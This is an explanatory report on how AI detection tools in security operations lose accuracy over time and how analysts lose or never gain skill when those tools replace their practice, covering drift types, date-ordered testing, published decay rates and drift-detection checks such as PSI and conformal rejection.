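# Model decay and the loss of analytic skill when AI tools replace practice

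## What decays when an AI tool takes over threat analysis

A threat analyst examines signs of possible attack or fraud and works out which are real threats. Many work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Bank fraud teams do similar work on payments, and intelligence agencies on reports and intercepted messages. In all three settings, AI tools now do part of the sorting and analysis that people used to do.

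When an AI tool takes over threat analysis, the tool can lose accuracy as attackers change their methods, and analysts can lose the skill to do the work without it, or never acquire that skill. Analysts who cannot do the work will also struggle to notice when the tool begins to fail. They must still handle the cases the tool cannot, but automation takes away the practice that prepared them for those cases.

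### From alert to report

An analyst's work starts with collecting evidence, then moves through triage, investigation and judgement to a written report. Machines do most of the collecting. Sensors on computers and networks send records to a central store, usually a security information and event management system (SIEM), and detection rules turn suspicious records into alerts. In triage, the analyst makes a first decision about which alerts to close and which to investigate.

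*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps first-hand, because two of the researchers worked as junior analysts during a fourteen-month study of a large university's security operations centre. For a typical alert, the analyst checked an outside address against threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and matched the device to a person. Only then did the analyst judge whether the alert was an intrusion or a harmless event that had tripped a rule. That judgement took a small fraction of the time, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

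Triage usually falls to the most junior staff. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which tier 1 analysts triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers. At the university, most analysts were students who stayed for one or two years, so working through the alert queue was also their training.

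Trained classifiers entered this sequence before language models did. They are fitted to past alerts whose outcomes analysts already know, and they mark each new alert to pass or to suppress. Related models rank the remaining alerts or group those that belong to one attack. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found comparatively little evidence that the tools stay effective as conditions change in a real centre.

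Language-model assistants mostly help with reading and writing. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and separated the uses practitioners had tried from those they only imagined. Practitioners already used the models to summarise threat intelligence, explain logs from unfamiliar devices, turn plain-language questions into SIEM queries and draft incident reports. For triage, most wanted assistance rather than automation. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had nonetheless used a language model on "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

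An agent is a language model that goes further than an assistant by running a series of lookups, each depending on the result of the last. Banstola and colleagues built one that queried the university's systems and drafted the report, while an analyst still made the decision. Analysts reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. That estimate compares measured times with analysts' recollections of how long the work took by hand. The managers let only experienced analysts use the agent, so the results come from people who had already learnt to do these lookups themselves.

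### How widely security teams use AI

SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). About 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of their security operations centre's workflow; the other 43% use them outside it. The most common approach, at 38%, is to run a vendor's product without customising it, which probably leaves many teams dependent on the vendor to keep the model current.

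A separate SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that 78% of 536 respondents actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. The most common use is now incident investigation, at 47%, which is further along the sequence than anomaly detection, the most common use in 2025. But only 27% of users describe their deployment as mature production, and 7% run AI with very little oversight.

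The 78% probably overstates how widely the field uses AI. All 536 respondents confirmed that their organisation was using AI or planning to, and SANS Institute (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Fortinet, which sell such tools, among the survey's fourteen sponsors. Still, the World Economic Forum found that 77% of organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity, so somewhat more than three in four seems a fair estimate for use of any kind. Crowley's 36% is a better guide to how many have built AI into the daily work of a security operations centre.

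### An example team

A hypothetical team receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are real attacks. Its AI tool passes 1,000 alerts to the analysts and closes the other 9,000 without anyone looking at them.

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes to analysts | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |
| Tool closes | 5 | 8,995 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of real threats among the cases someone examines. It is 1% in the full stream and 9.5% in the analysts' queue, because the tool has removed most of the harmless alerts. Among the closed alerts it is about 0.06%, or one attack in 1,800.

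The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real threats that a tool, an analyst or a team catches. The tool catches 95%. The analysts confirm 90% of the attacks they see, and they see only what the tool passes, so the team's rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or about 86 attacks in 100. The tool misses five and the analysts miss another nine or ten. A real team would struggle to measure these rates, because it would have to count the attacks that nobody caught. Bromiley found that only 25% of respondents track the detection rate for their AI tools, whereas 45% track time and cost savings.

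The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged as threats, here 905 of 9,900, or 9.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, here 95 of 1,000, or 9.5%. The two are easy to confuse. Although this tool clears more than 90% of harmless cases, 905 of the 1,000 cases it flags are harmless.

Real prevalence can be far lower. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the nine-person security operations centre of an American supercomputing centre. The operations centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were linked to a successful attack. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule had matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. At least 27% more came from failed attacks.

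At that prevalence, with its detection and false alarm rates unchanged, the example tool's precision would fall from 9.5% to about 0.1%. Analysts would then see one real attack in roughly 960 alerts. The example also makes the simplifying assumption that each attack triggers one alert. In one compromise that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single captured server set off 1,069 alerts of one type.

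### Model decay, deskilling and never-skilling

Model decay is the fall in a deployed model's accuracy as the world changes after training. Suppose the example team's tool was trained on data from a period when phishing emails carried infected attachments. Attackers then switch to links to genuine file-sharing sites, so their emails resemble thousands of harmless ones. The tool hasn't changed, but it now closes 20 of the 100 attacks instead of 5. The analysts are as skilled as before and still confirm 90% of the attacks that reach them, so the team catches 72.

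Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. For example, an analyst might spend six years tracing suspicious logins by hand, then two years reading an AI agent's account of each one. If the agent goes offline for a day, she works slowly and misses a stolen account that she would once have caught. Her unaided performance, or how well she does the task without the tool, has dropped below its earlier level.

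Her colleague joined after the agent arrived and misses the same stolen account. He has never traced a login from the raw records, so he has no such skill to lose. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. A refresher may restore her skill, but he needs the training that the alert queue used to provide. Testing one person before and after the tool's arrival can reveal deskilling, but detecting never-skilling requires comparing people who trained with the tool to people who trained without it.

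Automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's wrong output or miss what it failed to flag, is separate from skill loss, because even a fully skilled analyst can fall into it when busy. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried about it more as they handed more work to language models, and their concern shifted from false alarms towards missed attacks.

### Bainbridge's argument

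*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation can make the human part of a job harder. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but the designers' own errors then become a major source of trouble. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so they leave the rest to the operator, with little thought for how he will manage it.

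After automation, the operator's job is usually to watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may now be a beginner. Yet he takes over when something has already gone wrong, and running the plant then requires more skill than usual.

Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they build it by acting on a process and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge described never-skilling without using the term. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but someone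 who must step in suddenly does not have that time.

Bainbridge thought the job of monitoring an automated plant was close to hopeless. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because it is there to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. He can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, using the judgement that the computer replaced. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Automatic control can even hide a fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is beyond control.

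Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest spending on training. In 2026, one of Bromiley's respondents made much the same case for practice, arguing that without it, "when the AI fails, we'll lack the skills to address the security issues."

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. It gives reasons to expect skill loss but doesn't measure how fast or how far skills decline, and it applies only partly to threat analysis. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience through their normal work, and the example team's analysts still handle 1,000 alerts and 95 attacks a month. But they no longer see the other 9,000 alerts, the ordinary traffic from which a newcomer learns what harmless activity looks like. If an agent also gathers the evidence for the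 remaining 1,000, the analysts get even less practice.

Monitoring looks harder in security than in an industrial plant. A fault in a plant eventually disturbs something that an instrument measures, but if the tool wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, there may be no sign of the attack until the damage appears. An analyst searching the closed alerts would read about 1,800 alerts for each missed attack.

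## Why threat detection models lose accuracy, and how fast

Training fits a detection model to the features that accompanied attacks in past cases. The model then stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it, so its accuracy falls when new cases stop resembling the old ones. Several kinds of change can cause this, and a team that mistakes one for another is likely to choose the wrong fix.

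### What can change after training

Statisticians write x for the features of a case, such as the sender, links and attachments of an email, and y for its correct label, here "attack" or "harmless". P(x) describes how often each combination of features occurs. P(y) describes how common each label is, and the probability that y is "attack" is called the prevalence. P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the features, such as the share of attacks among all emails with the same features. A classifier estimates P(y|x) from the training data.

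P(x) changes when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the example team's company opens an office in Brazil, and Portuguese emails and logins from São Paulo start to arrive. They are as harmless as their English equivalents, but the model has few past cases like them and classifies them poorly. This is data drift, and it can happen quickly. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) note in *DRIFT*, a study of detectors that classify website names, that about a third of the entries in a list of the million most popular sites change within a year. Their detector flagged a legitimate Chinese site because the letter patterns in its name were unfamiliar.

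Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), which happens when the same features come to mean something else. In the earlier phishing example, a link to a genuine file-sharing site went from a sign of ordinary business to a possible sign of attack. More old emails would not help the model, because their labels reflect the old meaning. Researchers often use "concept drift" for any difference between training data and later data, but the narrower sense is more useful to a team because it separates concept drift, which makes some of the old examples misleading, from data drift, which may only require examples of the new kinds of case.

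Features can also change when the activity they measure has not. For example, a supplier might update the sensor on staff laptops so that a field that used to record seconds now records milliseconds. The model still returns a score for every alert and shows no error. This looks like data drift because P(x) has changed, but the right repair is to fix the data feed, since retraining on the faulty feed would build the fault into the next model.

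### When prevalence changes

A change in P(y) can make a tool look worse when it is working exactly as before. If p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

In the example team's alerts, 1% are real attacks (p). The tool passes 95% of attacks (d) and 9.1% of harmless alerts (f) to the analysts, which gives a precision of 9.5%. Suppose real attacks halve, from 100 to 50 in 10,000 alerts, and nothing else changes. The tool then passes an average of 47.5 attacks and about 905 of the 9,950 harmless alerts, so precision falls to about 5%. The tool still catches 95% of attacks and clears the same share of harmless alerts, but the analysts may well conclude that it is failing, because they now find one attack in every 20 alerts they see instead of one in every ten or eleven.

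The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose attacks rise to 120 a month while decay cuts the detection rate to 80%. The tool then passes 96 attacks and about 903 harmless alerts, so the queue still holds about 1,000 alerts and precision is 9.6%. The queue looks the same as before, but the tool now closes 24 attacks a month instead of five.

Precision is the easiest of these measures for a team to calculate, because it needs only the alerts that analysts have already investigated. But precision also depends on prevalence, so it can fall when the model hasn't decayed or hold steady when it has. The detection rate doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, but it is much harder to measure.

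Strictly speaking, a change in prevalence also shifts P(y|x), since any given alert is less likely to be an attack when attacks are rare. Unlike in the phishing example, the attacks look the same as before. The team can correct for the change by adjusting the score at which the tool raises an alert, without replacing the model.

### Opponents who respond to the detector

Attackers change their methods when a detector starts to block them, so a successful detector contributes to its own loss of accuracy. In most fields, what a model predicts doesn't change in response to the model. Tumours, for example, don't change shape because a hospital has bought software to find them.

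Lee and colleagues describe this for botnets, networks of infected machines under one controller. The malware generates many domain names by algorithm so that the machines can still reach their controller after defenders block some of the names. Its writers keep revising the algorithm to get past filters, while legitimate companies choose increasingly varied names, so malicious and legitimate names grow more alike. The researchers plotted both groups on a map of their model's internal representation, and the distance between the groups' centres shrank from 86.5 in 2017–2019 to 76.8 in 2023–2025. Maps of this kind distort distances, so the figures illustrate the trend rather than measure it.

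Attackers who adapt to a detector keep the methods that get through and drop those that don't, so their attacks move towards the cases the model gets wrong. Ordinary drift is accidental and sometimes makes attacks easier to detect. Attackers also have more reason to adapt as a detector becomes widely used, since a product that guards thousands of companies is worth more effort to defeat than a university prototype. Most published tests use prototypes or old data, so they probably understate how quickly a widely sold tool would lose accuracy.

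### Testing in date order

For years, the usual way of testing malware detectors hid their decay. In cross-validation, researchers shuffle all their samples, split them into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This works well if the data don't change over time. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and after a shuffle, almost every family in the test data also has members in the training data, including some that appeared later than the test samples. When a new family appears, a deployed detector has to recognize it without having trained on any of its members.

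*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. It tested two well-known detectors: DREBIN, a linear classifier that uses features read from an app's files, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls operating system functions.

The scores are F1 values, calculated as 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate). F1 is low if either precision or detection rate is low. The example team's tool has a 95% detection rate, but its F1 is only 0.17 because its precision is 9.5%.

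| Dates of the training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use, and both detectors did worst there. The mistake in the third row is less obvious. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a model can separate them by age, for example by checking for operating-system functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. It then scores well without having learnt much about what makes an app malicious.

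Testing on an unrealistically high share of malware can also hide decay. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data that was 86% malware, whereas estimates of the malware share among Android apps in general range from 6% to 18.8%. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with dates mixed and 0.96 when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, so little decay was visible. At that share of malware, a program that flagged every app would score 0.95.

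*TESSERACT* therefore sets three constraints on a fair test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless samples must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test data must match the share expected in actual use.

Date-ordered tests produce a series of scores instead of one, which makes detectors harder to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a summary called AUT, for area under time:

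AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here N is the number of test periods and f(k) is the score in period k, usually F1. The formula averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages the results. For example, a detector with F1 scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 has pair averages of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, so its AUT is 0.80.

A detector that scored 0.80 in every period would have the same AUT as the declining one. A team that retrains its tool after every period would do better with the declining detector, because it would only ever use it near 0.95, while a team that expects to go years without retraining would do better with the steady one. AUT also depends on how long the test lasts. Over the first two periods alone, the declining detector's AUT is 0.90. The scores for each period are therefore more useful than AUT to a team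 deciding when to replace a model.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 in an extended version of *TESSERACT*. They again found that removing the biases could lower performance by up to 50%. They also examined malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced.

Results may be unreliable even when a study follows the constraints. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five Android detectors on two datasets from the same years. Both datasets had appeared in papers at leading security conferences and followed the accepted guidelines. The detectors' performance still differed strikingly between the two, and Chow and colleagues identified five further sources of bias in timing and sampling.

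Small decisions about the data could plausibly change a measured decay rate substantially. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and left out the roughly 13% of apps flagged by one to three. Other researchers require ten engines, which probably leaves them with malware that is more blatant and easier to detect. A decay rate describes one detector on one dataset, so a team can't simply apply it to its own tool.

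### Published rates of decay

The steepest recent declines are in detectors of malicious Android apps. Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Moirae*, trained several older detectors on apps from 2011–2016 and tested them on apps from each year between 2017 and 2021. CL-Malware's accuracy fell from 92.46% in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021, and DroidEvolver's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The collection held roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, so guessing would be right about half the time. If 2021 had the same balance, CL-Malware had lost nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. It can keep learning from newly labelled apps, but in this test its training data stopped at 2016.

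The decline was probably uneven. CL-Malware's accuracy over all five years was 84.88%, but a steady fall between the two end points would have given an average of 77%. Either accuracy stayed high for some years and then dropped sharply, or the sample contained few apps from 2021, which would make the last figure imprecise.

Domain-name detectors have decayed more slowly. Lee and colleagues trained a range of them on names from 2017–2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. One, HMT, missed 6.9% of malicious names in 2020 and 10.3% in 2025, while its false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 7.2%. If the example team ran HMT on 10,000 names a month with 1% prevalence, missed threats would rise from about seven to ten a month, and false alarms from about 230 to 715. The team's analysts would notice the extra false alarms long before the extra misses.

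Much of HMT's change came between 2023 and 2024, when its false alarm rate rose from 2.8% to 6.6%. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to new services and more inventive branding, but their data changed at about the same time. The number of malware families in the collection jumped from 81 to 148 in 2024, and new harmless names fell from more than five million in 2022 to under a million a year from 2023 on. These changes in the data may explain part of the apparent decay.

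*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) trained a Windows malware classifier on EMBER, a standard set of features such as byte counts and file headers. The training programs all appeared before June 2022, and the test programs appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. Over four successive test periods of four to seven months, the classifier's F1 was 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905, a loss of 4.3 points in little more than a year. This gives an AUT of about 0.93. However, all the malware belonged to 17 known families, so the test included new members of known families but no new families.

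The slowest decay appears in *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector for web pages, such as fake virus warnings and technical-support scams, that push visitors into harmful actions. The model examines a screenshot of the page and its visible text. In the first test, it caught more than 99% of these pages at a false alarm rate of 1%. Several months later, King and colleagues collected pages from ten campaigns that were new to the model, and it still caught 97.8%.

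| Detector | Training data | Measure | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-Malware, Android apps (Zeng and colleagues) | 2011–2016 | Accuracy | 92.5% in 2017 | 61.5% in 2021 |
| HMT, domain names (Lee and colleagues) | 2017–2019 | Detection rate | 93.1% in 2020 | 89.7% in 2025 |
| HMT, domain names (Lee and colleagues) | 2017–2019 | False alarm rate | 2.3% in 2020 | 7.2% in 2025 |
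| EMBER classifier, Windows programs (Karbab) | Before June 2022 | F1 | 0.948 in mid-2023 | 0.905 in late 2024 |
| Manipulative web pages (King and colleagues) | First collection | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Above 99% | 97.8% some months later |

The rows use different measures and different shares of malware, so the sizes of the falls are only roughly comparable.

### Why some detectors last longer

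Time explains part of the gap. King and colleagues waited months before testing, whereas Zeng and colleagues' last test apps dated from five years after the training data ended. The EMBER classifier also lost only a few points over its first year or so. A small early loss is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stay accurate, especially if CL-Malware did stay accurate for some years before it declined.

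How fast a model loses accuracy probably also depends on which features it uses. A scam page has to persuade a person, so it needs the alarming message or the fake prize, and a model that detects those will recognise many new campaigns. King and colleagues report that completely novel designs are rare, though they still consider periodic retraining necessary. By contrast, a botnet's domain names can look like anything, as long as infected machines can work them out. Features that an attack needs in order to succeed should stay useful for longer than features the attacker can change freely.

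New attack families reduce a detector's accuracy more than new members of old families do. A detector that Lee and colleagues built to resist drift missed about 5% of malicious names across all the test years, but 14% of those from the 83 families absent from its training data. A team whose opponents mostly reuse old tools may see little decay for a long time, then a sudden loss of accuracy when a new family appears.

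The result for manipulative web pages is also less certain than it looks. The later test contained only 137 malicious pages, and the model missed three of them, a detection rate of 97.8%. The harmless pages came from the original collection, so the test could not show whether false alarms had risen. In the domain-name study, HMT's performance changed most in false alarms.

Scammers also had no reason yet to adapt to a research prototype. King and colleagues gave some idea of what adaptation could do when they used full knowledge of the model's image analysis to alter test pages and mislead it. Detection fell to 56% at the second-highest of five levels of alteration and to 4% at the highest. After they retrained the model on similarly altered pages, it caught at least 98% at every level. Real scammers would seldom know the model in such detail, but they could invent alterations that the retraining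 had not covered. The detector's slow decay over several months therefore shows how it copes with changes that scammers make for other reasons, but is little evidence of how it would cope with changes meant to evade it.

### How language-model tools age

A language model's general training ends at a cutoff date, so it includes nothing about malware families, software flaws or internet services that appeared later. An assistant that explains logs or judges emails can therefore go out of date like any other model. Its errors may also be harder to notice, because it can write a fluent account of a program it has no information about.

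Retrieval can make up for some of this loss of accuracy. The tool searches a current source, such as a threat-intelligence service, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Karbab's system, AsmRAG, applies the idea to malware. A language model converts each function in a suspect program into a list of numbers, and functions that do similar things get similar lists. The system then looks up the most similar functions in a database of known programs. It flags a function if malicious examples dominate these matches, and flags the program if more than 15% of its functions are flagged. When an analyst confirms a detection, the system can add the case to the database at once, without retraining. The database is then the part that ages fastest, and its quality depends on the analysts who confirm the cases.

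Many tools run on a model that the vendor hosts, and the vendor can change the version without telling its customers. Performance may then shift overnight, in either direction, although neither the threats nor the team's settings have changed. Zeng and colleagues built Moirae, a system that uses one language model to collect evidence about an app and another to judge whether it is malware, and tested it with different judges while keeping the evidence model the same. The system caught 93.3% of malware with GLM-5.1 as judge, 87.7% with GLM-4.7-Flash, from the same model family, and 83.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer whose vendor made such a swap could lose or gain more in a day than the EMBER classifier lost in a year. Teams that run a vendor's product without customising it may be especially exposed to these changes.

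Vendors also replace models so often that a version may be gone before it loses much accuracy. But each replacement makes the team's earlier test results out of date, and analysts who had learnt where the old version tended to go wrong have to start again.

Zeng and colleagues argue that language models should drift less than older detectors, because an attacker's aims, such as extortion or deceptive advertising, change more slowly than the code that carries them out. Their detector, Moirae, runs each app for two minutes in a simulated phone and records the screen, the user's possible actions and the calls to the operating system. A separate language-model agent interprets each kind of evidence, and a judge combines their findings. On apps from 2017–2021, Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% every year, while CL-Malware's fell to 61.5%.

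But the comparison is unfair to the older detectors. Their training data ended in 2016, so every test app was newer than anything they had trained on. Moirae's language models were released years after the last test app, and their training text may include articles about the malware families in the test, which is the kind of advance information that *TESSERACT*'s first constraint is meant to prevent. Zeng and colleagues report no check for this.

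By 2021, Moirae's detection rate had fallen to about 77%, though its accuracy was still about 90.7%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the missed malware to malicious behaviour that did not occur during the two-minute run. Accuracy can stay high despite a modest detection rate when most test apps are harmless, and Moirae's published scores for 2017–2021 imply that only about 25% of its test apps were malware, against about 50% for the older detectors. Detection and false alarm rates don't depend on that share, so they allow a fairer comparison. Over the five years, Moirae caught slightly less malware than CL-Malware (83% against 86%) but had a lower false alarm rate (about 9% against about 16%, both calculated from the published scores).

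Two other results have similar problems. In the Windows test, AsmRAG's F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.951, a smaller loss than the EMBER classifier's. Karbab kept the database in strict date order, but Qwen3-Embedding, the language model that encodes the functions, came out in 2025, after the last test program. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small language model, to recognise malicious domain names. Its performance barely changed between 2020 and 2025, but it was poor throughout, with a false alarm rate of about 20% and about 19% of malicious names missed. Llama 3 also came out in 2024, so most of the test years had passed before its general training ended.

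Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model released in 2018, on domain names from 2017–2019 and tested it only on names from 2020–2025. It missed about 7.6% of malicious names, compared with 8.8% for HMT, and its false alarm rate also rose in 2024 and 2025. But BERT is much smaller than the models behind today's assistants, and none of these studies tests one of those models only on threats that appeared after its training. A fair test would fix the model version, record its cutoff date and use only cases first seen after that date. Until someone reports such results for current models, slower drift is a reasonable hypothesis about them, but it does not justify checking them less often.

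### How fast the threat is changing

Most of these decay rates come from years when attackers had little help from capable AI systems, and that help is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, has found that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles within months. If the length of attacks AI tools can carry out also doubled every six months, it would quadruple in a year, so a team that retrains its detector annually could face much more capable attack tools each time.

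However, METR measures AI models on set tasks, and real attacks may change more slowly. Criminals may lack access to the best models, and many don't need new methods while the old ones still work. But if AI makes new variants easier to produce, attackers can adapt to a detector sooner, and today's detectors may decay faster than the ones in these studies did.

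## How to notice that a detection model has decayed

A team can't measure a detector's accuracy until it knows which recent cases were attacks, and it often learns this late. The most common drift tests track a model's error rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that these tests are of limited use for malware because they need the true labels immediately, and those usually arrive after a significant delay. Labeling also takes analysts' time. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 samples a day.

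The labels a team does collect cover false alarms better than missed attacks. The example team's analysts investigate the 1,000 alerts that the tool passes each month, so they soon learn about its false alarms. Nobody looks at the other 9,000, so an attack among them gets its correct label only if someone traces an intrusion back to the closed alert, perhaps months later. Even the labels from investigated alerts may be wrong if analysts trust the tool too much to disagree with it.

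Some checks need no new labels because they detect change rather than errors. They are easy enough to run every day, but they flag harmless changes and miss some harmful ones. Checks that use labelled cases measure errors directly but take more work.

### Comparing new cases with the training period

The cheapest check compares recent data with data from the training period. The team picks a feature, or the model's own score, divides its values into groups, and compares the share of cases in each group then and now. Credit-scoring firms have long done this with the population stability index, or PSI:

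PSI = the sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is a group's share of cases in the training period and p is its share now. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the example team groups its alerts by the tool's score:

| Score | Training period (q) | This month (p) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.0154 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
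| High, passed to analysts | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |

The PSI is about 0.047. According to the rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial one. Yet the analysts' queue has grown from 1,000 alerts to 1,500.

These cut-offs are only conventions. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality in medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2. The right cut-off also depends on the number of groups and cases. With ten groups and 100 alerts from each period, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, but with 10,000 alerts from each it gives about 0.002. PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period, so teams have to merge rare groups before calculating it. For example, a PSI based on language becomes infinite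 when the first Portuguese email arrives from the new office in Brazil.

A more serious weakness is that attacks are too rare to move the index much. In the earlier phishing example, decay made the tool close 20 attacks a month instead of five. If nothing else changed, the share of alerts passed to analysts would fall from 10% to 9.85%, and a PSI calculated on passed and closed alerts would be about 0.00003, which is too small to notice.

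Harmless changes can move the index a lot. The Brazilian office would trigger an alarm, and so would the switch from seconds to milliseconds in the sensor example. The second alarm is useful even though the model hasn't decayed, because the team can use it to find the faulty data feed.

PSI measures one feature or score at a time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers many features at once. The test fits a boundary around most of the samples in one batch, then counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of outside to inside changes by more than a set amount, the test signals drift. This can reveal unusual combinations of features that each look normal alone. On a full stream of alerts, though, the harmless majority would still dominate the result.

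### Checking whether a case resembles its predicted class

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a method that examines each case individually. It works alongside an existing classifier and tests whether a new case resembles past cases of the class that the classifier has chosen. It has four steps:

1. The team chooses a nonconformity measure, which scores how unlike the past members of a class a case is. For a linear classifier such as DREBIN, this can be the case's distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless apps. The closer a case lies to the boundary, the less typical it is of its class.
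2. The team calculates this score for a set of past cases with known labels, the calibration set.
3. When a new case arrives, the classifier predicts its class as usual. The method then calculates a p-value, the share of calibration cases in that class that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If the p-value is at or above a threshold for that class, the method accepts the prediction. Otherwise it rejects the prediction, and the team can set the case aside for an analyst.

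For example, suppose the tool classifies an email as harmless, but only 12 of 1,000 past harmless emails are at least as unusual. The p-value is 0.012. If the threshold for harmless emails is 0.05, the method rejects the prediction.

The team sets the thresholds in advance, using the calibration set to find values that separate the classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. Barbero and colleagues looked for the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted predictions while rejecting fewer than 15% of all predictions. Once the thresholds are set, the method needs no new labels. If the share of rejected predictions rises from month to month, the model is probably ageing.

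Jordaney and colleagues claimed that their method identifies an ageing model well before its performance starts to fall. But their Android test joined two separate collections of apps, which made drift unusually easy to spot. Barbero and colleagues measured how much the malware in the test data differed from the malware in the training data. On a scale where zero means no difference, the original test scored 697, while a more natural collection from 2014–2018 averaged 190. A revised version of the method still did better than existing alternatives on the natural collection, which supports the general approach, but the claim of early warning is based on the easier test.

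The revision also made the method fast enough to be practical. The original version retrains the classifier once for every training case, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the new collection. A version that calibrates on a single held-out part of the training data took 11.5 hours.

The method flags unfamiliar cases, so it misses attacks that look familiar. For example, a phishing email with a genuine file-sharing link may get a high p-value as a harmless message. The method would also reject many of the Brazilian emails, which are unfamiliar but harmless. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a later method, CADE, that also explains what makes a drifting sample new, which could help an analyst dismiss such cases quickly.

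Someone also has to examine the rejected cases. A 15% rejection rate would give the example team up to 1,500 extra cases a month on top of its usual 1,000, or about 83 a day in total. That is slightly more than an average company's estimated capacity. The 15% limit applied only to the calibration data, so the workload would probably grow as new cases became less like that data.

### Watching the alert rate at a fixed threshold

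A detector raises an alert when a case scores above a threshold, which a team usually sets to produce a tolerable number of false alarms. If the model's scores shift, the number of alerts changes even though the threshold hasn't. The team can count alerts without labels, and the analysts who investigate them will find out whether the extra ones are false.

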